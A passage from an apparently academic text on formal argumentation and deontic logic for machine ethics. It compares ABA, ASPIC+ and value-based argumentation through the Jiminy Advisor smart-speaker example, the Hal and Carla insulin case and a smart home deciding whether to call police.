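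Either approach could go badly wrong for the rescuer with the small boat. Cancelling both her duties because they conflict would permit her to leave Ann and permit her to leave Ben, so nothing would require her to save anyone. Pigozzi and van der Torre check permissions for consistency one at a time, because rules can permit a door to be open and permit it to be closed without permitting both at once. The rescuer's designers would need to take a similar precaution or add a separate duty to save someone.

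A strong permission can defeat an obligation instead of giving way to one. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) use this in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* to define obligations with exceptions, where an act is obligatory if the norms require it and no strong permission allows the opposite. If the coastguard had explicitly released the ship from helping, an encoder could derive *maritime_yields* from that release. The assumption *may_refrain* could never support that conclusion, because it holds only when the duty to assist has already failed.

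## A moral adviser that answers to several parties

The captain of the Sea Watch 3 faced two conflicting laws, but a device in someone's home may face different norms from the law, its manufacturer and its user. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) describe a program that combines such norms and recommends what the device should do. They named it after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. They wanted it to settle conflicts without taking a majority vote or always putting the same party first.

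Their example is a smart speaker that records its users. The recordings point to a serious danger to society, such as an event that could kill many people. The three parties supply six norms:

| Party | Norm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A device that the firm makes should comply with the law | *comply* |
| Law | A firm doing business in Norway must follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation | *gdpr* |
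| User | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy | *protect* |
| User | A device that finds a threat should report it to the authorities | *report* |
| Manufacturer | A device that finds a threat should collect data without asking the user | *collect* |
| Manufacturer | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there | *business* |

Liao and colleagues also list which conclusions conflict. *Protect* and *comply* count against each other, as do *protect* and *collect*, and *collect* and *gdpr*. *Protect* also counts against *report*, and *collect* against *comply*, but not the other way round. They don't explain why these last two conflicts run only one way, or why protecting privacy conflicts with obeying the law but not with obeying the GDPR, which is a privacy law.

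### From separate parties to a ranking

The program works through four levels, and can stop at the first one that leaves no conflict between obligations. Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions, which give these results:

| Level | What the program combines | Obligations in each extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; each party stands alone | Law: *comply*. User: *protect*. Manufacturer: *collect* |
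| 2 | The parties' arguments | {*collect*, *report*} or {*protect*} |
| 3 | The parties' norms | {*comply*, *report*, *gdpr*}, {*collect*, *report*} or {*protect*, *gdpr*} |
| 4 | The norms and a ranking of the parties | {*comply*, *report*, *gdpr*} |

At level 1, the user's norms favour privacy over reporting a threat to many lives. Few users would want this result, which occurs only because the conflict between *protect* and *report* is one-directional. Liao and colleagues also describe a test that finds the largest consistent sets of norms, which gives the user two positions, one for each norm.

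At level 2, the duty to comply with the law disappears because *collect* defeats *comply*, and *comply* can't defeat *collect*. Liao and colleagues count the conflicts involving *comply* as solved at this level, but the manufacturer prevails over the law only because of how someone filled in the list. If *comply* also counted against *collect*, there would be a third extension containing *comply* and *report*.

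At level 3, one argument can combine norms from different parties. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the firm does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires the firm to follow the GDPR. This argument defeats *collect*, which brings *comply* back into one of the extensions, so there are more conflicts than before. Combining norms also gives the manufacturer a reason to leave out its norm about registration, since the program can't derive the duty to follow the GDPR without it. Liao and colleagues' partial safeguard is that every party's norms are open to public scrutiny.

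Combining norms can also help. In a variant, the law permits the firm not to protect privacy, instead of requiring it to follow the GDPR. Permissions defeat obligations in this system, so *protect* is defeated and the only extension contains *comply* and *report*. But Liao and colleagues also have the permission defeat *collect*, which is strange, because a firm that need not protect privacy has less reason to avoid collecting data. Without that defeat, the speaker would collect data and report the threat, and would have no duty to comply with the law.

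At level 4, the adviser adds norms of its own about which party takes priority. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. The law also outranks the user when there is a threat; otherwise, the user outranks the law. With these norms, *comply* defeats both *protect* and *collect*, and the speaker obeys the law, follows the GDPR and reports the threat. If it had found no threat, it would have protected its users' privacy and followed the GDPR.

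The outcome for the user therefore depends on whether the recordings show a threat. Liao and colleagues treat this as a fact to keep the example short, but they acknowledge that parties may dispute it. They don't let a party trigger a ranking in its own favour merely by asserting its view of the situation.

Their method of comparing arguments includes another, less obvious ranking, because the program ignores any party whose norms both arguments use. The argument for *gdpr* uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, and the argument for *collect* uses only the manufacturer's. Once the manufacturer is ignored, *collect* has no party to compare with the law, so *gdpr* would win even if the adviser ranked the manufacturer above the law.

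Liao and colleagues call the result a moral agreement, but at level 4 the adviser reaches it by ranking the parties, without the user or the manufacturer agreeing. The paper takes this ranking as given. For sensitive uses, Liao and colleagues suggest that the parties might accept the result of the earliest level without a conflict, so that the adviser ranks them only when necessary. In a short summary with the same title, Liao, Pardo and colleagues explain that designers shouldn't settle every conflict before selling the device, because the parties can change during its lifetime and keeping their norms separate shows who supported which decision.

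### Rules that allow exceptions

Jiminy's norms are *defeasible rules*, meaning their conclusions can fail even when their conditions hold. The system adapts this idea from ASPIC+, an argumentation framework that grew out of a European research project. Modgil and Prakken explain in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation* that ASPIC+ has both strict and defeasible rules, and both certain and uncertain premises.

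They illustrate it with a man called John. Holland Park is in London, so if John was in the park this morning, he was in London. That step is strict, so a critic can attack only the claim that he was in the park. Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at the time, and witnesses usually tell the truth. But John is a suspect in a robbery in the park, and Jan is his friend, so Jan has a reason to lie.

ASPIC+ allows three kinds of attack on an argument. *Undermining* denies an uncertain premise. *Rebutting* supports a conclusion that conflicts with the conclusion of a defeasible step. Jan's statement does this if the belief that John was in the park rests on someone having seen him there. *Undercutting* denies that a defeasible step works in this case. Jan's friendship with John does this because it makes Jan's word unreliable, though it is not evidence about where John was. Jiminy uses only rebuttals.

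ABA has only strict rules, so we can encode each of the speaker's norms by giving it an assumption that the norm applies, as in the example of the thieves. Let *l* and *g* be the assumptions for the law's two norms, *p* and *r* for the user's, and *m* and *b* for the manufacturer's, each pair in the order of the table. The facts are *made_by_firm*, *collects_data*, *threat* and *registered*.

```
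comply   ← made_by_firm, l
gdpr     ← business, g
protect  ← collects_data, p
report   ← threat, r
collect  ← threat, m
business ← registered, b

l_fails  ← protect
l_fails  ← collect
g_fails  ← collect
p_fails  ← comply
p_fails  ← collect
r_fails  ← protect
m_fails  ← protect
m_fails  ← gdpr
```

Nothing attacks *b*, so every stable extension contains it. If *m* holds, it defeats *l*, *g* and *p*, which leaves *r* without an attacker. If *m* fails, *g* holds, and *l* and *p* attack each other. The stable extensions are therefore {b, m, r}, {b, g, l, r} and {b, g, p}. They support exactly the three sets of obligations that Jiminy found at level 3.

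ABA can also reproduce the other levels. For level 2, the encoder gives the manufacturer's *business* a different name, so that the law's rule can't use it. For level 4, ranking *l* and *g* above the other parties' assumptions in ABA+ leaves {b, g, l, r} as the only stable extension.

Whoever encodes the norms still has to decide which assumption each conflict attacks. *Collect* defeats *g*, the assumption that the GDPR norm applies. If *g* were missing and *collect* attacked *b* instead, a duty to collect data would imply that the firm didn't do business in Norway. That is the same kind of mistake as concluding that Alice had no grant because she had a duty to pay. ASPIC+ avoids it here because a rebuttal attacks the step that produced the conflicting conclusion.

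### What survives translation

The method used for the speaker comes from Heyninck and Straßer (2016), in *Relations between assumption-based approaches in nonmonotonic logic and formal argumentation*. Other researchers had already translated ABA into ASPIC+, but whether ASPIC+ could be translated into ABA was an open question. Heyninck and Straßer turn each defeasible rule *n* into two strict ones:

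```
conclusion ← conditions, n_applies
n_fails    ← contrary_of_conclusion
```

They prove that, without priorities, the translation preserves what follows under the stable and preferred tests. This holds whether a conclusion has to follow from some extension, from every extension or from what all the extensions share, so the translation also preserves floating conclusions. In this sense, ASPIC+ without priorities is no more expressive than ABA.

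However, their printed definition seems to leave out undercutting. In ASPIC+, an argument that Jan's word is unreliable here would deny the name of a rule, but neither of the two new rules turns that denial into an attack on *n_applies*. The encoder can fix this by adding the rule n_fails ← n_undercut. The translated framework may also not be flat, since ASPIC+ lets rules derive uncertain premises, which the translation treats as assumptions.

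Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, is another special case of ABA. A *default* lets someone draw a conclusion if a condition holds and a further statement, the *justification*, is consistent with everything else they accept. In their 1997 paper, Bondarenko and colleagues treated the consistency of each justification as an assumption whose contrary is the justification's negation, and added each default as a rule alongside the rules of classical logic. The stable extensions then match the extensions of default logic, so Horty's account of moral conflict carries over to ABA as well.

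Default logic attaches an assumption to a statement, whereas Heyninck and Straßer attach one to a rule. Suppose the traveller has promised to meet his friend, and the friend also needs his advice. Two defaults support keeping the appointment. Both have the justification that he meets his friend, so they share one assumption, and an attack on it defeats both. If each norm has its own assumption, whoever encodes the norms can cancel the promise because of duress without cancelling the need for advice.

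The match can fail once priorities are added. Čyras and Toni extended an earlier translation from ABA to ASPIC+ to include preferences, and found an example in which ABA+ and ASPIC+ reach different conclusions. Systems can differ in whether a ranking deletes attacks or reverses them. Deletion left the traveller with two conflicting duties, and it can do the same to the speaker. If the norm about the GDPR is removed and the law is ranked above the other two parties, the program accepts {b, l, m, r} under deletion, which includes the duties to comply and to collect, but only {b, l, r} under reversal. Liao and colleagues included reversal in Jiminy, citing ABA+.

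Heyninck, Pardo and Straßer (2017), in *Assumption-Based Approaches to Reasoning with Priorities*, compare deletion and reversal within ABA and find that neither method always accepts more than the other. They also translate reversal into deletion, and deletion into plain ABA, so plain ABA can reproduce the results of both. But someone who switches systems while keeping the same rules and ranking may get a different moral verdict.

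### Giving up a principle or an inference

When the traveller stops at the accident, it seems natural to say that the step from "I promised" to "I should go" fails this time. Modgil and Prakken, citing the philosopher John Pollock, argue more generally that it can be rational to support a claim with grounds that don't guarantee it, and that such an argument can fail even if all its premises are true. Jan's friendship with John, for example, doesn't show that witnesses are generally unreliable.

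This also describes Ross's prima facie duties well. In ABA, the encoder has to explain that rejecting *keep_promises* doesn't mean rejecting the principle, whereas a defeasible rule makes that clear from the start.

Defeasible rules also make the case of the two people in the water easier to encode. An encoder can write one general rule that a rescuer should save anyone in danger. Its applications to Ann and to Ben are separate inferences, so one can fail while the other succeeds. In ABA, the encoder had to write a separate assumption for each person. Heyninck and Straßer's translation would have produced those two assumptions automatically, because it gives each application of a rule its own name.

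Sometimes, though, people do want to reject the principle itself. Someone who thinks the ballroom's norm against men dancing together is unjust doesn't mean that it fails only when Bob is there. Treating the norm as a premise lets a critic reject it once, for every case. ASPIC+ can do this with an uncertain premise, and ABA can do it by giving the rule two assumptions:

```
not_intend ← same_sex_partner, norm_is_valid, norm_applies
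```

An argument that the norm is unjust would defeat *norm_is_valid*, and an argument that tonight is an exception would defeat only *norm_applies*. The choice between premises and inferences therefore matters less for the verdict than for what the reader can learn from a rejected assumption. If an encoder uses one assumption for both purposes, the reader can't tell an unjust norm from an exception to a good one.

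The best argument for ABA is that its encodings are simple to check, because everything that can fail is listed as an assumption and every reason for it to fail is a rule. In an ASPIC+ encoding, a reader has to check which premises are uncertain, which rules are defeasible, which conclusions conflict and which arguments are stronger. ABA's simplicity also makes it easier to prove general results, such as the one about splitting a framework into parts.

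However, ABA encodings can be harder to read. The speaker's six norms needed six assumptions and eight extra rules for the conflicts. If a third party also wanted the speaker to protect privacy, Jiminy's list of conflicts would stay the same, but the ABA encoding would need another assumption and two more rules to defeat that assumption. Defeasible rules are probably the better notation for lawyers and engineers writing norms together, and a program could translate them into ABA afterwards.

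### Audiences with different values

The parties in Jiminy supply different norms. In *value-based argumentation*, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2003, different *audiences* can instead share the same arguments but disagree about how to rank the values that the arguments promote. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

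In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2006) apply this to two diabetics, Hal and Carla. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes hers. If he takes it and either of them has money, Carla can replace it in time, because Hal can pay her or she can buy more herself. If neither has money, Carla will die.

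The values are each person's life and each person's freedom, which here means having money to spend. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom. Factual claims have the value of truth, which every audience ranks highest, so nobody can reject a fact because it is inconvenient. This leaves Hal with five ways to rank the values:

| Hal's ranking | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
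|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: his life, his freedom, her life, her freedom | take | take | take, don't pay | take, don't pay |
| Self-interested: his life, her life, his freedom, her freedom | take | take | take and pay | take, don't pay |
| Impartial: both lives equally, then both freedoms equally | don't take | take | take and pay | take; paying is optional |
| Noble: her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom | don't take | take | take and pay | take and pay |
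| Sacrificial: her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom | don't take | don't take | take only if he pays | take only if he pays |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the impartial ranking, which ranks the two lives equally, morally correct. But when neither Hal nor Carla has money, under this ranking Hal should leave the insulin and die. The argument for taking the insulin is that Hal will otherwise die, and the argument against is that Carla will die if he takes it. The second argument attacks the first, but the first does not attack the second. Because an attack succeeds when the values are equal, the direction of the attack determines which of them dies.

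This doesn't fit Atkinson and Bench-Capon's claim that a just legislature would be indifferent between the two deaths. In ABA, an encoder could make the two arguments attack each other, which would give two stable extensions, one for each life. That seems a better way to represent impartiality.

Hal also doesn't know whether Carla has money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon hold that a ranking justifies an act only if it supports the act in every situation Hal might be in. If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay, even though Carla might have been able to buy more herself. If he has none, the impartial ranking doesn't support the same act when Carla has money as when she doesn't. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking the insulin excusable in this case, because Carla may well survive and they think expecting him to die to protect her money would be too demanding.

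Their approach reverses the usual order of moral reasoning in ABA, where principles are part of the input. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought people should work through a hard case in detail and then draw a principle from it to use in similar cases. Hal's principle could be to take the insulin and pay if he has money. This principle doesn't depend on whether Carla has money, because Hal couldn't use a principle that depended on facts he couldn't know.

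Value-based argumentation is particularly good at preserving overridden reasons. If Hal puts his own life first and neither he nor Carla has money, the argument against taking her insulin doesn't defeat the argument for taking it. Nothing defeats the argument against taking it, so both arguments belong to his extension. He acts on the argument for taking the insulin, and the other remains as a reason he couldn't answer, which Williams would recognise as a source of regret. In plain ABA, an encoder would have to derive Carla's claim separately, as with Ben's claim on the rescuer.

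The system still needs a rule for turning a ranking of single values into a ranking of positions, and the choice of rule can matter a lot. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) presents an early version of Jiminy with the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. One extension supports calling the police and promotes legality and health. Another opposes calling them and promotes responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customer's good and health. The ranking of values puts legality first and health last.

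Under the *democratic* rule, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, the first contains one that ranks at least as high. Only the extension with legality meets this condition, so the home calls the police. Under the *elitist* rule, one set is at least as good as another if the other contains some value that ranks no higher than anything in the first. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie. Even with the same norms, facts and ranking of values, whether the home calls the police depends on which rule the designer chose.
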